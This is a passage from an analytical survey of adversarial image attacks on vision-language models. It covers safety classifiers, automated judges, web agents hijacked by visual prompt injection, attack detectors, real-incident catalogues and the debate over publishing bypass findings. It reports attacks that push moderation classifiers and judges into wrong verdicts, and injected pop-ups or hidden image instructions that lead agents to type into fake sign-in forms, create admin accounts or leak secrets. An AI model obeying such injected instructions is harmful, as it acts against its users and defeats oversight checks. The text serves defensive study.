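| None | 93.3% | 2.2% | not given |
| Similar object | 73.7% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Similar object with target features | 73.7% | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Target object | 90.6% | 47.1% | 35.9% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the carrier helps attacks transfer, especially when it looks like the target. But in the last row the target object is in the picture. If an ambulance is parked behind the teapot, reporting an ambulance is hardly a mistake. The five classifiers already reported the target for 35.9% of the pictures before the attack, which raised that share by only about 11 points. When the carrier only resembled the target, so that the target label would be wrong, few attacks transferred.

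The researchers' own, milder correction excluded every picture for which a classifier already had the target in its top five. This lowered the success rate, averaged over similar-object and target carriers, from 21–30% to 17–26%, depending on the version. The two calculations seem consistent only if the attack also pushed the target out of the top five for many pictures that previously had it there. The true gain from the attack is therefore uncertain.

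The third step adds to the problem. When the carrier is the target object, the check accepts a picture as soon as ResNet-50 ranks the target among its ten most likely labels, which favours pictures in which a classifier can already detect the target.

### Has the correct label changed?

With a pixel budget of 8/255, a picture of a cat almost always remains a picture of a cat, but without such a limit the tester has to check. Jiang and colleagues showed all 5,400 of their carrier pictures to three people, who picked the primary subject from four options. The majority chose the intended subject in 5,398 cases. This is strong evidence that the intended subject, such as a teapot, remained the main object, but Jiang and colleagues didn't ask whether the picture also contained the target, such as an ambulance. A better check would include a separate question about the target, such as "Is there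 an ambulance anywhere in this picture?"

The lighting study needs a similar check because everyday scenes often contain several objects. In one example, OpenCLIP changed its answer from "banana" to "bicycle" while its attention moved to the wheel of a cart. The new answer was wrong, but it would have been defensible if the wheel had belonged to a bicycle. People should also look at the lit version, in case the triangle hides a small object.

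Using another model to check the labels is cheaper but can build that model's errors into the test. In their audit, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues searched for animal pictures using CLIP to measure whether the pictures still resembled the right animal, although CLIP was also under test. Software drew the outlines for some of the segmentation tests, and GPT-4o wrote some of the questions and answers. If GPT-4o misreads a photograph, a model that reads it correctly loses a point. People can estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample, and 200 pictures are enough to detect an error rate of about 5%.

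Tests with sticky notes are easier to interpret, because Westerhoff and colleagues ask what object the picture shows and have a second version of each photograph with the writing painted over. If a model answers correctly for the painted-over version but not for the handwritten one, the word almost certainly misled it.

### Realism and control

These tests cover handwriting, camera angles, reflections and odd backgrounds, which are absent from tests that limit pixel changes to 8/255. They are also closer to what an ordinary person could do on purpose or by accident. For example, a shopkeeper might put a handwritten sign next to fruit without meaning to mislead a model.

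In these tests, the tester can no longer search all changes up to a stated size, or even define such a size. GPT-4o's accuracy of 96.8% is an average over notes that people happened to write, and someone who tried many words, sizes and positions for each object would probably find more errors. Accuracy fell as the notes took up more of the picture, so even the average depends on how close the photographers stood.

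Testers can regain some control by changing one thing at a time, as with the painted-over notes, but they often have to give up realism to do so. Zhao, Hu and colleagues kept the phone on a tripod, which made the clean and lit videos easy to compare. A robot or a car would see the same triangle from changing angles and distances, and their test doesn't measure how long the error would last under those conditions.

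## Tests of safety classifiers, automated judges and agents

Companies often build VLMs into larger systems, where they may screen uploaded pictures, score the output of an image generator, or operate a web browser for a user. Tests on open models show that small image changes can reverse many of these components' decisions. The resulting harm depends on the rest of the system and on how rare attacked images are among ordinary ones.

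### Why a component needs a test inside its system

Llama Guard 3 Vision is Meta's safety classifier for chatbots that accept pictures. It can check the user's request, the chatbot's answer, or both. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) used PGD to alter the pictures in 100 harmful conversations, with full access to the classifier and a budget of 8/255. The attack raised the share of conversations that the classifier wrongly passed from 21% to 70% when it checked requests, but only from 6% to 22% when it checked answers. Even when the attack could replace the whole picture, the share for answers reached only 27%. The classifier apparently classifies answers mostly by their text, which an attacker can't edit directly.

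In a service that runs both checks, a harmful exchange has to pass both, so an attack of this strength would succeed at most 22% of the time. A tester who measured only the request check would instead conclude that most attacks get through. For the attack to succeed, the chatbot would also have to produce a harmful answer to the altered picture, and Chi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew that answer in advance.

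Adding the second check can block more harmless conversations. On Meta's internal test set, the classifier wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless requests and 1.6% of harmless answers, so a service that blocks a conversation when either check flags it would block between 5.2% and 6.8% of harmless conversations.

Results also depend on how developers connect the components. GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify a conversation, and Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. This probably contributed to GPT-4o's high rate of wrongly flagged requests, 48.5%.

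Tests that vary only the inputs also can't detect the risk that someone has altered an open moderation model's weights. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tests of such tampering.

### Error rates at a million images a day

A moderation classifier produces a false negative when it passes a harmful image and a false positive when it flags a harmless one. The false negative rate is the share of harmful images that it passes, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags.

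Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, 1% of them harmful. Suppose also that its classifier has the error rates that Chi and colleagues measured for answers, a false negative rate of 8.4% and a false positive rate of 1.6%. The classifier would catch 9,160 of the 10,000 harmful images and miss 840. It would also flag 15,840 of the 990,000 harmless images, so 63% of its 25,000 daily flags would be wrong. If a person needed 30 seconds to check each flag, checking them all would take 208 hours of work a day.

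On Meta's test set, 96.1% of the flags were correct, but the published figures imply that about 30% of that set was harmful. If only 0.1% of a platform's images were harmful, the same error rates would mean that one flag in 18 was correct.

Many classifiers give each image a score, and the platform flags every image that scores above a threshold. The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold. It assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful images follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold produces the error rates given above.

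| Threshold | False positives a day | False negatives a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49,500 (5%) | 300 (3%) | 16% |
| As in the example | 15,840 (1.6%) | 840 (8.4%) | 37% |
| High | 4,950 (0.5%) | 1,720 (17.2%) | 63% |
| Very high | 990 (0.1%) | 3,300 (33%) | 87% |

Moving the threshold lowers one error by raising the other. To lower both, the platform needs a classifier that separates the two groups better.

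*UnsafeBench* (2024), a benchmark of about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures, shows a similar trade-off between two real classifiers. In tests on hateful images, Q16, which uses CLIP, missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%.

### Image safety classifiers under attack

All these rates describe unaltered images. The researchers behind *UnsafeBench* also attacked seven open classifiers. For each one, they drew 500 pictures that it had classified correctly, and repeated this three times, so accuracy before the attack was 100% by construction. The budget was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 steps out of 255. They tried random noise, the fast gradient sign method, PGD with up to 100 steps, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary between classes. The table gives the accuracy of five classifiers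 on real-world pictures:

| Classifier | Random noise | Fast gradient sign | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% |

The researchers averaged the four columns, getting 29.9% for NudeNet and 72.5% for LLaVA, and concluded that classifiers built from VLMs are the most robust. But the average includes random noise, which isn't an attack, and the lowest figure in each row is a better estimate of robust accuracy.

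LLaVA's lead may also come partly from weak attacks. DeepFool found many errors that PGD missed, which suggests that the PGD search was poor. In the white-box tests described earlier, a stronger attack at a larger budget left LLaVA with no correct answers.

The same researchers then fine-tuned LLaVA on their labelled pictures to make PerspectiveVision. Its accuracy under PGD was 92.6% on test pictures from the benchmark. A later result makes this look too optimistic. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, altered 750 unsafe pictures using ordinary LLaVA and showed them to PerspectiveVision. Its safety score, apparently the share of pictures it passed as safe, rose from 26.5% to 60.7%. Their perturbation limit of 8/255 was about three times that of the earlier test, but they didn't use PerspectiveVision's own gradients.

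Another problem with comparing commercial moderation services is that they start from different sets of flagged images. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tests each service only on pictures that it flagged before any alteration. Of 1,000 unaltered pictures, OpenAI's service flagged 91.2%, Amazon's 96.2% and Google's 98.5%. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the alterations, but it excludes 88 pictures from the robustness test of OpenAI's service. If those were borderline cases, the remaining pictures would be harder to get past the service, and its attack success rate would be misleadingly low.

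### Harmless pictures that set off the alarm

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that attackers could find it useful to make a safe conversation look unsafe, a kind of attack that Chi and colleagues considered but didn't think would be useful. In the paper's scenario, someone alters ordinary photographs and posts them online. When other people download the pictures and use them in an image editor or a chatbot, its safety classifier blocks the request. If this happens often enough, users may lose trust in the service or switch off its safety features where they can.

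Shi and colleagues tested four open classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, on 100 photographs from each of two collections, with full access to each classifier. At a perturbation size of 16/255, between 75.6% and 85.9% of requests triggered an alarm, compared with almost none before the pictures were altered. The low starting rate does not measure the classifiers' usual false positive rate, because the researchers had already removed pictures and requests that caused alarms without an attack.

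The attacker in this scenario doesn't know what the user will ask, so Shi and colleagues tested the pictures on realistic requests that they hadn't used in the search. On one collection, their attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision succeeded for 98.9% of the requests used in the search and 82.8% of the new ones. For an older method that optimises only over sample requests, the figures were 96.5% and 68.7%. Shi and colleagues got better results on new requests by also moving the picture's embedding towards those of many different unsafe pictures.

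The pictures rarely worked on a classifier other than the one they were made for, with success rates of 0.7% to 3.7%. The attack is therefore mainly a risk for services that use an open classifier the attacker can identify. Transfer may improve if each picture is made on several surrogate models at once instead of a single classifier, as in the successful transfer attacks on commercial models. Compression and smoothing helped only a little, lowering the success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision at 8/255 from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2%, even though the attack wasn't designed to withstand them.

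Disrupting a large platform would take a lot of altered pictures. In the example above, a thousand of them a day would add about 800 false alarms to the 15,840 that occur anyway. The attack seems more worrying for a particular picture that many people want to share, such as a news photograph.

### Judges that look at the picture

In the transfer tests described earlier, GPT-4o judged written descriptions and was not given the altered pictures. Other automated judges take the picture as input. Developers of image generators use them to rate how well a picture matches its caption, and platforms can use them to rate how safe it is. Anyone who submits a picture can therefore try to alter it to raise its score.

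Wang and colleagues used two open models with 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, as judges. They tested 11 methods for turning a model's answers into a score. Some methods use the probability that the model answers "yes" to one question, such as whether the picture shows what the caption describes. Others split the caption or the safety rules into smaller questions and combine the answers, and others ask the model for a rating. The researchers altered 750 pictures from the image generator DALL-E 3 to test caption matching and 750 unsafe pictures to test safety judgments. They had full access to the judges and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

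The table gives mean scores out of 100, before and after the attack, for six of the methods:

| What the judge rates | Scoring method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with caption | Probability of one answer | 63.0 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 89.0 |
| Match with caption | Several small questions | 87.4 → 98.1 | 82.4 → 96.6 |
| Match with caption | Direct rating | 89.2 → 89.9 | 82.0 → 93.2 |
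| Safety | Probability of one answer | 62.3 → 83.4 | 46.5 → 86.2 |
| Safety | Several small questions | 59.6 → 60.6 | 81.8 → 98.7 |
| Safety | Direct rating | 78.1 → 80.3 | 27.9 → 83.3 |

LLaVA was already a poor judge of safety before any attack, rating the unsafe pictures 78.1 out of 100, so the small changes in its direct safety ratings aren't a sign of robustness. Qwen2.5-VL initially rated the same pictures much more sensibly, and the attack raised its mean rating by 55 points. Random noise raised that rating by 5 points, so arbitrary changes to the pictures could explain only a small part of the attack's effect.

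The main danger for benchmarks is that someone could raise an image generator's rank by altering its pictures. Two generators on a leaderboard may be only a few points apart, and an 11-point gain in direct ratings, as with Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, would reverse their order. The cheater wouldn't need the exact judge, since pictures altered for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL also raised the caption-matching scores given by the 32-billion-parameter version by 3.6 to 11.4 points.

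The evidence that the attack works on commercial judges is much weaker. With GPT-5 as the judge, it raised three mean scores by 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points. Changes this small could easily be noise, although Wang and colleagues call the result robust transfer. Such changes would also rarely alter a ranking, so this attack poses little risk to a leaderboard that uses GPT-5 as its judge.

Processing the pictures before scoring them helps only if the attacker hasn't planned for it. With one caption-matching method, Qwen2.5-VL scored the altered pictures at 89.0, compared with 75.4 for the originals. Random cropping lowered that score to 79.9, but when the researchers included such processing in their search, the score after cropping was 87.8. Organisers could instead run the competing generators themselves, which removes the easiest opportunity to alter the pictures, and have people check a sample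 of the highest scores.

### Agents that act on what they see

A web agent is a program that lets a model click and type on websites. Given a task such as finding a cheap hotel, the model looks at the screen, chooses an action, and looks again. Prompt injection means putting content into the material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Researchers call it visual prompt injection when the content reaches the model through a picture or a screenshot. An injected instruction can make an agent act on a website, whereas the sticky notes in the previous section could only make a model give a wrong answer.

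Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, separate three outcomes:

- **Diverted:** the agent reaches a page that the attacker controls.
- **Engaged:** the agent interacts with that page, for example by clicking on it.
- **Compromised:** the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as typing into a false sign-in form, granting a permission or requesting a file.

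The same agent can look very different depending on whether a study measures attempted or completed attacks. Zhang and colleagues also ran an undefended agent on VPI-Bench, an earlier benchmark that states the malicious task openly. The agent tried to follow the injected instruction in 98.8% of runs but completed the attacker's task in only 35.1%. It mostly failed at tasks with several steps, so a more capable agent might have been easier to compromise.

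Recording outcomes separately also avoids crediting a defence for attacks that would have failed without it. In the researchers' own tests, one undefended agent reached the attacker's page and then stopped without interacting with it in 15.3% of runs. A study that counted every incomplete attack as a successful defence would include these runs.

Attacks adapted to each defence compromised the agents in about 92% of runs on average. The average was about the same across 10 defence configurations for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. Fixed attacks compromised undefended agents in 89% to 92% of runs, and most defences barely lowered that rate. Adaptation made the most difference against the defence that had worked best against fixed attacks, raising the compromise rate from 16–24% to about 80%.

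These rates come from simulated pages and probably don't carry over directly to real browsing. Each page was a screenshot of one of ten websites with a pop-up on top, and each website had only one user task. Since the background was a picture, the agent probably couldn't make much progress except by responding to the pop-up. The main tests used an open model with 8 billion parameters. Successful pages usually worked on two other open models too, but the researchers didn't test any large commercial model. They also counted typing any text into the false sign-in form as a compromise, even if it didn't include a password. But they limited each search to ten rounds, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

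False positives are a serious problem for agents too. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their attack pages, which cut the compromise rate to 0%. But the retrained detector raised an alarm on 39% of harmless pop-ups with one type of agent and 77% with the other, up from about 1%. Even at 39%, an agent would stop at every second or third harmless pop-up. The researchers tested the detector against fixed attacks, so the 0% isn't evidence that it would resist an attack adapted to it.

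### Detecting altered images from a model's responses

Instead of trying to classify an attacked image correctly, a system can try to recognise that someone has altered it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, do this by comparing an image with many unrelated captions. The idea is that an attack on CLIP disturbs these similarities too, in ways that an ordinary picture wouldn't. Their detector works in four steps:

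1. A CLIP-type model computes the image's similarity to 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants.
2. It does the same for three slightly changed copies, for example shifted or blurred ones.
3. A program summarises the results in 43 numbers. These describe how the similarities are spread over the seven groups, whether related prompts get similar values, how far the pattern is from that of clean images, and how much it changes between copies.
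4. A small neural network turns the 43 numbers into a score, and the system flags images that score above a threshold.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on three datasets of small images, with three CLIP-type models and five attacks. Most of their results are ROC-AUC values, which give the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The values ranged from 91.0% to nearly 100% when they trained and tested the detector on the same attack, and from 90.1% to 99.8% when they trained it only on PGD and tested it on the other four attacks.

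The paper gives an error rate for only one set-up, PGD on CIFAR-10 with one of the models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the detector caught 92.9% of attacked ones. It caught 74.1% using only the summaries of the seven groups, and 88.3% when the comparison between copies was added. That improvement fits the earlier observation that small changes to an image affect attacked and clean embeddings differently.

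Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried attacks that took the detector into account. Against these, its ROC-AUC ranged from 76.9% to 86.0% on two of the collections. It did better than four older detectors based on distances between embeddings, which scored between 61.7% and 78.4% against attacks adapted to them.

The drop in ROC-AUC for PGD on CIFAR-10, from 98.7% to 82.4%, is larger than it may look. If the detector's scores for clean and attacked images follow two bell curves of equal width, 98.7% corresponds to catching 93% of attacked images at a 5% false positive rate, which is almost exactly what the researchers measured. By the same calculation, 82.4% corresponds to about 37%. This estimate is rough because the two tests had somewhat different set-ups.

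Even without an adaptive attacker, a much simpler detector that uses only CLIP's confidence in its top class did better than the new one in several of the Tiny-ImageNet tests. In one of them, it scored 99.5%, compared with 91.7% for the new detector. It did far worse on the STL-10 dataset, where its scores ranged from 58.3% to 91.2%.

The new detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image, or about eight hours for a million images on one high-end graphics processor, so speed isn't a major obstacle. The rarity of attacks is a bigger problem. If 100 of those million images were attacked, the detector would catch about 93 and wrongly flag about 50,000 others, so only about one flag in 540 would be correct. A platform couldn't reasonably block images on that basis, but it could send the flagged ones to a second, slower check.

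## Reports of real attacks and surveys of practitioners

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, but criminals have also attacked systems that read images, and some stole millions of dollars. The documented cases involved forged documents, false camera feeds and redrawn logos. None is known to have involved a small pixel change computed from a model's gradients. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give this absence, because such a change would be hard to notice.

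### Tests, attacks and ordinary failures

Take a phishing detector, a program that looks for fake websites made to collect people's passwords. It compares the logo on each page with a list of known brands, and it might miss a page for any of these reasons:

- A researcher altered the logo to see whether the detector would notice (a demonstration).
- A criminal altered the logo to get the page past the detector (an attack).
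- The bank changed its logo last month and the list is out of date (an ordinary failure).

The detector's log may look the same in all three cases, but only the attack is evidence that someone with something to gain thought the method was worth using.

The best-known catalogue of such cases is *ATLAS* (2026), from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. The July 2026 version has 68 cases, of which MITRE labels 50 as exercises and 18 as incidents. These labels don't quite match the distinction above. For example, one incident is a 2020 security lapse at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, in which security researchers gained access.

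### Image-based cases in ATLAS

Four of the 18 incidents involve pictures given to a recognition system or an identity check:

| Date | System | Method | Evidence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | Face recognition at a Shanghai tax office | False camera feed | Report by Ant Group's security team | $77 million |
| 2020–2021 | ID.me's identity checks for unemployment benefits in California | Forged driving licences | Criminal conviction | At least $3.4 million |
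| 2022 | Commercial phishing detector | Logos altered by hand | The detector's logs | None described |
| 2024 | Identity checks at financial services | Tool that generates fake documents and selfie videos | Security company's discovery of the tool on sale | No particular theft described |

In the ID.me case, one man filed at least 180 false claims under stolen identities. He used forged licences with photographs of himself in disguise and wore the same disguise in his selfies, so the face comparison correctly matched the two. The system failed by accepting the forged licences, so adversarial training of the face-recognition model wouldn't have helped.

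The Shanghai fraudsters fed false pictures into a system that expected a live camera. A MITRE fact sheet calls this "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system". The term is reasonable if it means any hostile act, but readers could confuse the fraud with the pixel-altering attacks studied in the research literature. The $77 million involved isn't evidence of what adversarial examples cost.

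The altered logos come closest to what researchers call an adversarial example, because someone deliberately changed a picture and an image classifier got it wrong. They fooled the component that detects brand impersonation, but other components still flagged the pages. This is a real example of the earlier point that an attack on one component may not get past the whole system.

ATLAS also includes image-based exercises, which had no victims but show that vision systems can fail. In 2020 a Microsoft team used an automated program to alter a picture until a new product misclassified it, and a MITRE team fooled a commercial face-identification service with physical objects. In 2024 the identity-checking company iProov got face-swapped pictures past the checks in a mobile service.

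### News reports from 2025 and 2026

Image-based attacks appeared in the news several times in 2026, but the following reports all describe demonstrations:

- In June, Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reported that a team at Florida International University had used small pixel changes to get past the safety training of small models.
- In July, Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, covered a test by the security company DeepKeep. An instruction that people couldn't see in a picture led a model to create an extra administrator account.
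- The same month, TechNews' *惡意程式碼不用藏在程式裡，研究：一張圖片就能讓 AI 助理偷走專案機密* (2026) described researchers who hid instructions in an image file to make a coding assistant leak a project's secrets.
- In September, University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announced that black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle.

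The headlines are mostly about what a picture "can" do, which readers can easily mistake for a report of a real attack. Universities and security companies also have good reasons to publicise their demonstrations, whereas a criminal with a working method has every reason to keep it secret. News coverage is therefore a poor guide to whether demonstrations or real attacks are more common.

ATLAS lists seven incidents dated 2025 or later, and none of them used a picture to mislead a model. Two involved text instructions aimed at AI systems. In June 2025 the security company Check Point found a malware prototype containing a message meant to make AI malware detectors classify the malware as harmless, but the message didn't work on the models it tested. In July 2025 someone inserted destructive instructions for an AI agent into an Amazon coding tool, but according to Amazon a syntax error stopped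 them from running.

### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), a group that included researchers from Meta, Norton and universities, examined this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no real incident caused by an adversarial example or the use of gradients.

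Apruzzese and colleagues then examined data from a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, so these were mostly ordinary failures. The researchers examined a small part of the rest more closely, and they have released screenshots of 100 pages that they call evasive. These pages used methods that had been known for decades. The phishing case in ATLAS comes from the same work, so the two don't count as separate evidence.

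Facebook's spam filter illustrates why simple attack methods might be enough, or even better. Its early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The final decision combines several layers and comes after a delay, so an attacker can't easily tell which change helped.

The other case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it needs, but an attacker who pays for people's time might well prefer the method that took more queries and less work.

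The underlying argument is that attackers pick the cheapest method that works, which rarely involves computing gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

They advise researchers to model the attacker's aims against the whole system and to count people's time among the resources used. They want companies to offer bug bounties and share how their systems fit together. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This supports the earlier case for run-time defences that use few resources.

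### A larger set of phishing pages

For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected real phishing pages reported between July 2021 and July 2023, ran detectors on 451,514 of them, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Attackers had removed logos or login forms, changed a logo's colours, or written "facebook" in capitals.

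The researchers also altered logos themselves, some with visible changes and some with computed perturbations. Both kinds could seriously mislead detectors that rely on logos, and the computed attacks transferred between detectors. So computed attacks would probably work, but criminals could often evade these detectors by deleting the logo.

However, some of the failures were not evasions. About 31% of the pages imitated brands that were missing from the training data, so a detector had no logo to match them to. Researchers also can't tell from a page alone whether someone typed "FACEBOOK" to avoid a detector or just made a careless copy.

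### Could computed attacks go unnoticed?

Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their conference slides that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers sometimes repeat their conclusion without adding to the evidence. For instance, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues when it notes the lack of evidence for real gradient-based attacks.

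The sample of phishing pages has a particular weakness. It was drawn from pages about which the detector was unsure, but a successful computed attack often makes a model confident in the wrong answer, as in the tests by Goodfellow and colleagues. Experts might therefore never have seen a well-made attack. The sample was also small. Even if the 100 pages were a random sample and none involved gradients, the true share among similar pages could be as high as 3%.

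Ji and colleagues avoid the first problem because they started from pages that people had reported as phishing, whether or not a detector had flagged them. But a person inspecting a screenshot wouldn't see a change of a few colour steps. The detectors were also research models that Ji and colleagues had retrained, and criminals had no reason to optimise their pages against them.

An attacker can also optimise an input without gradients by running an automated search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, much as Square Attack does with images. Such searches may be harder in practice than in published studies. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but common mistakes in those studies exaggerate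 how well the attacks work on commercial cloud services.

The strongest reason to expect change is that AI agents could do the expert's work at low cost. If an agent can download a published attack, adapt it and run it overnight, the economic argument is much weaker. Criminals already use AI models in other ways. In 2025 Ukrainian authorities reported malware that uses a language model to write its commands, and the fake-identity tool in the table above lets buyers use methods they couldn't develop themselves.

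However, cheaper labour also helps with the simple methods. An agent that can optimise pixels can also redraw logos or forge licences by the thousand. Computed attacks should become common only where the simple methods stop working, or where a hidden change is worth more to the attacker than a visible one. An agent that reads web pages and can spend its user's money is a plausible target for hidden changes.

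### What practitioners report

Surveys could reveal attacks that never reach a database. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about how they protect machine-learning systems from attack. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. Even so, 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools. The sample included no start-ups, and Kumar and colleagues warn that it may not represent industry as a whole.

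A sample of 28 is also too small to detect rare events. Even if none of the 28 had noticed an attack, about 10% of similar organisations could still have noticed one. An organisation without the tools to secure its models probably can't recognise an attack on them either.

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues ran a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), which asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced and how worried they were. Respondents' prior knowledge influenced how they saw the threat, so a lack of concern may reflect either a low risk or a lack of training. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a newer interview study, describes an earlier one in which Franziska Boenisch and colleagues questioned 72 practitioners. Boenisch's team found low awareness of security threats and attributed this to the priority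 practitioners gave to making systems work.

In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues compared the assumptions in research with the answers of 271 practitioners and found that research often assumes the attacker has information that outsiders rarely have. Practitioners' low concern about attacks may therefore be partly justified. But access can be easier than a company expects. ATLAS includes a 2025 exercise in which the security company Skyld recovered image models, some of them encrypted, from the Google Photos app, which gave it white-box access to them.

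These surveys cover machine learning in general, from spam filters to credit scoring. Those from 2020 to 2022 were also done before companies began using VLMs that write text, so they provide little information about attacks on today's models.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The number of cases in ATLAS doesn't measure risk. On the original *Case Studies Page*, the editors explain that they chose cases to cover a range of attacks, attackers and systems. They weren't trying to show what is common. Many cases also come from security companies, which gain publicity from them. When Trend Micro announced its accepted case in 2025, it called the achievement rare because ATLAS had taken only 31 since 2020.

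The total has since more than doubled, but attacks may not have, because some of the growth comes from older cases that MITRE added late. It added the 2022 phishing case in September 2025 and the 2024 identity-fraud tool two months later.

Under-reporting, on the other hand, lowers the count. A bank that has paid out on a forged identity may prefer not to publicise it, and a platform that passes an altered picture usually doesn't know it. Nobody publishes how many pictures these systems processed either, so the number of incidents can't be converted into a rate.

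A platform could try to estimate the rate by searching a random sample of its uploads for altered pictures. But if attacks are rare, false alarms would far outnumber real finds, as with the detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far in the previous section. Staff couldn't pick out the altered pictures by eye, so the platform would need a far more accurate test to publish a useful figure.

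## Whether publishing bypass findings helps defenders or attackers

A bypass finding is a demonstrated way to make a model or classifier fail despite a protection meant to prevent it. It could be an attack that defeats a published defence, or a type of altered image that gets past an upload filter. Researchers who publish one inform both defenders and attackers of a weakness.

Nobody knows how often criminals use computed image attacks, so nobody can directly measure how much harm publication adds. The indirect evidence favours publishing attacks on open research models in full. Publishing early is much riskier when the bypass works on a product in use, and the outcome depends mainly on how fast the company can fix the flaw.

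### Five claimed benefits

The best-supported benefit of publishing bypass findings is that it corrects false claims of robustness. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that, by July 2018, Carlini and his colleagues had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than originally claimed. Researchers have broken many more since. A developer who chose one of those defences because of its original figures would have had much less protection than expected.

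Publication also lets others reproduce an attack and find errors in the reported results. The large disagreement over M-Attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 came to light only because several groups could run the attack. However, reproducing an attack takes working code or a very full description, which an attacker also needs. An attack on a commercial product cannot be reproduced once the company changes the model. This argument for publishing is therefore stronger for open models, since anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

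There is good evidence that publication prompts fixes, though it comes from ordinary software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosing a flaw made a vendor that hadn't yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on a given day. If the daily chance rose from 2% to 4.8%, for example, half of all flaws would be patched within about 14 days instead of 34. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that immediate disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

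The data are old, covering 2001 to 2003, according to *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code that reanalysed them. There seems to be no comparable study of VLMs, and fixing a VLM differs from patching software. A patch usually removes the flaw, whereas adversarial training leaves many errors in place and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. A company can quickly block one published picture and still be vulnerable to others made with the same method.

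Buyers and regulators could use bypass findings to compare products. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a benchmark, meant partly for them, that measures how well AI systems resist attempts to get past their safety rules. But a buyer can use a failure rate without seeing the attack, so this benefit supports publishing results, but not necessarily methods. There seems to be no study of whether a published bypass has ever changed a purchasing or regulatory decision.

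Published attacks may also teach researchers to test defences properly. In a 2020 blog post, Carlini wrote that there was a good case that evaluations were improving, since people at least tried to attack the defences, but that in almost all cases they still didn't do it correctly. In the 2026 studies described earlier, only some developers published adaptive attacks on their own defences. Better testing has become more common, but it is unclear how much published attacks contributed.

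### Four claimed risks

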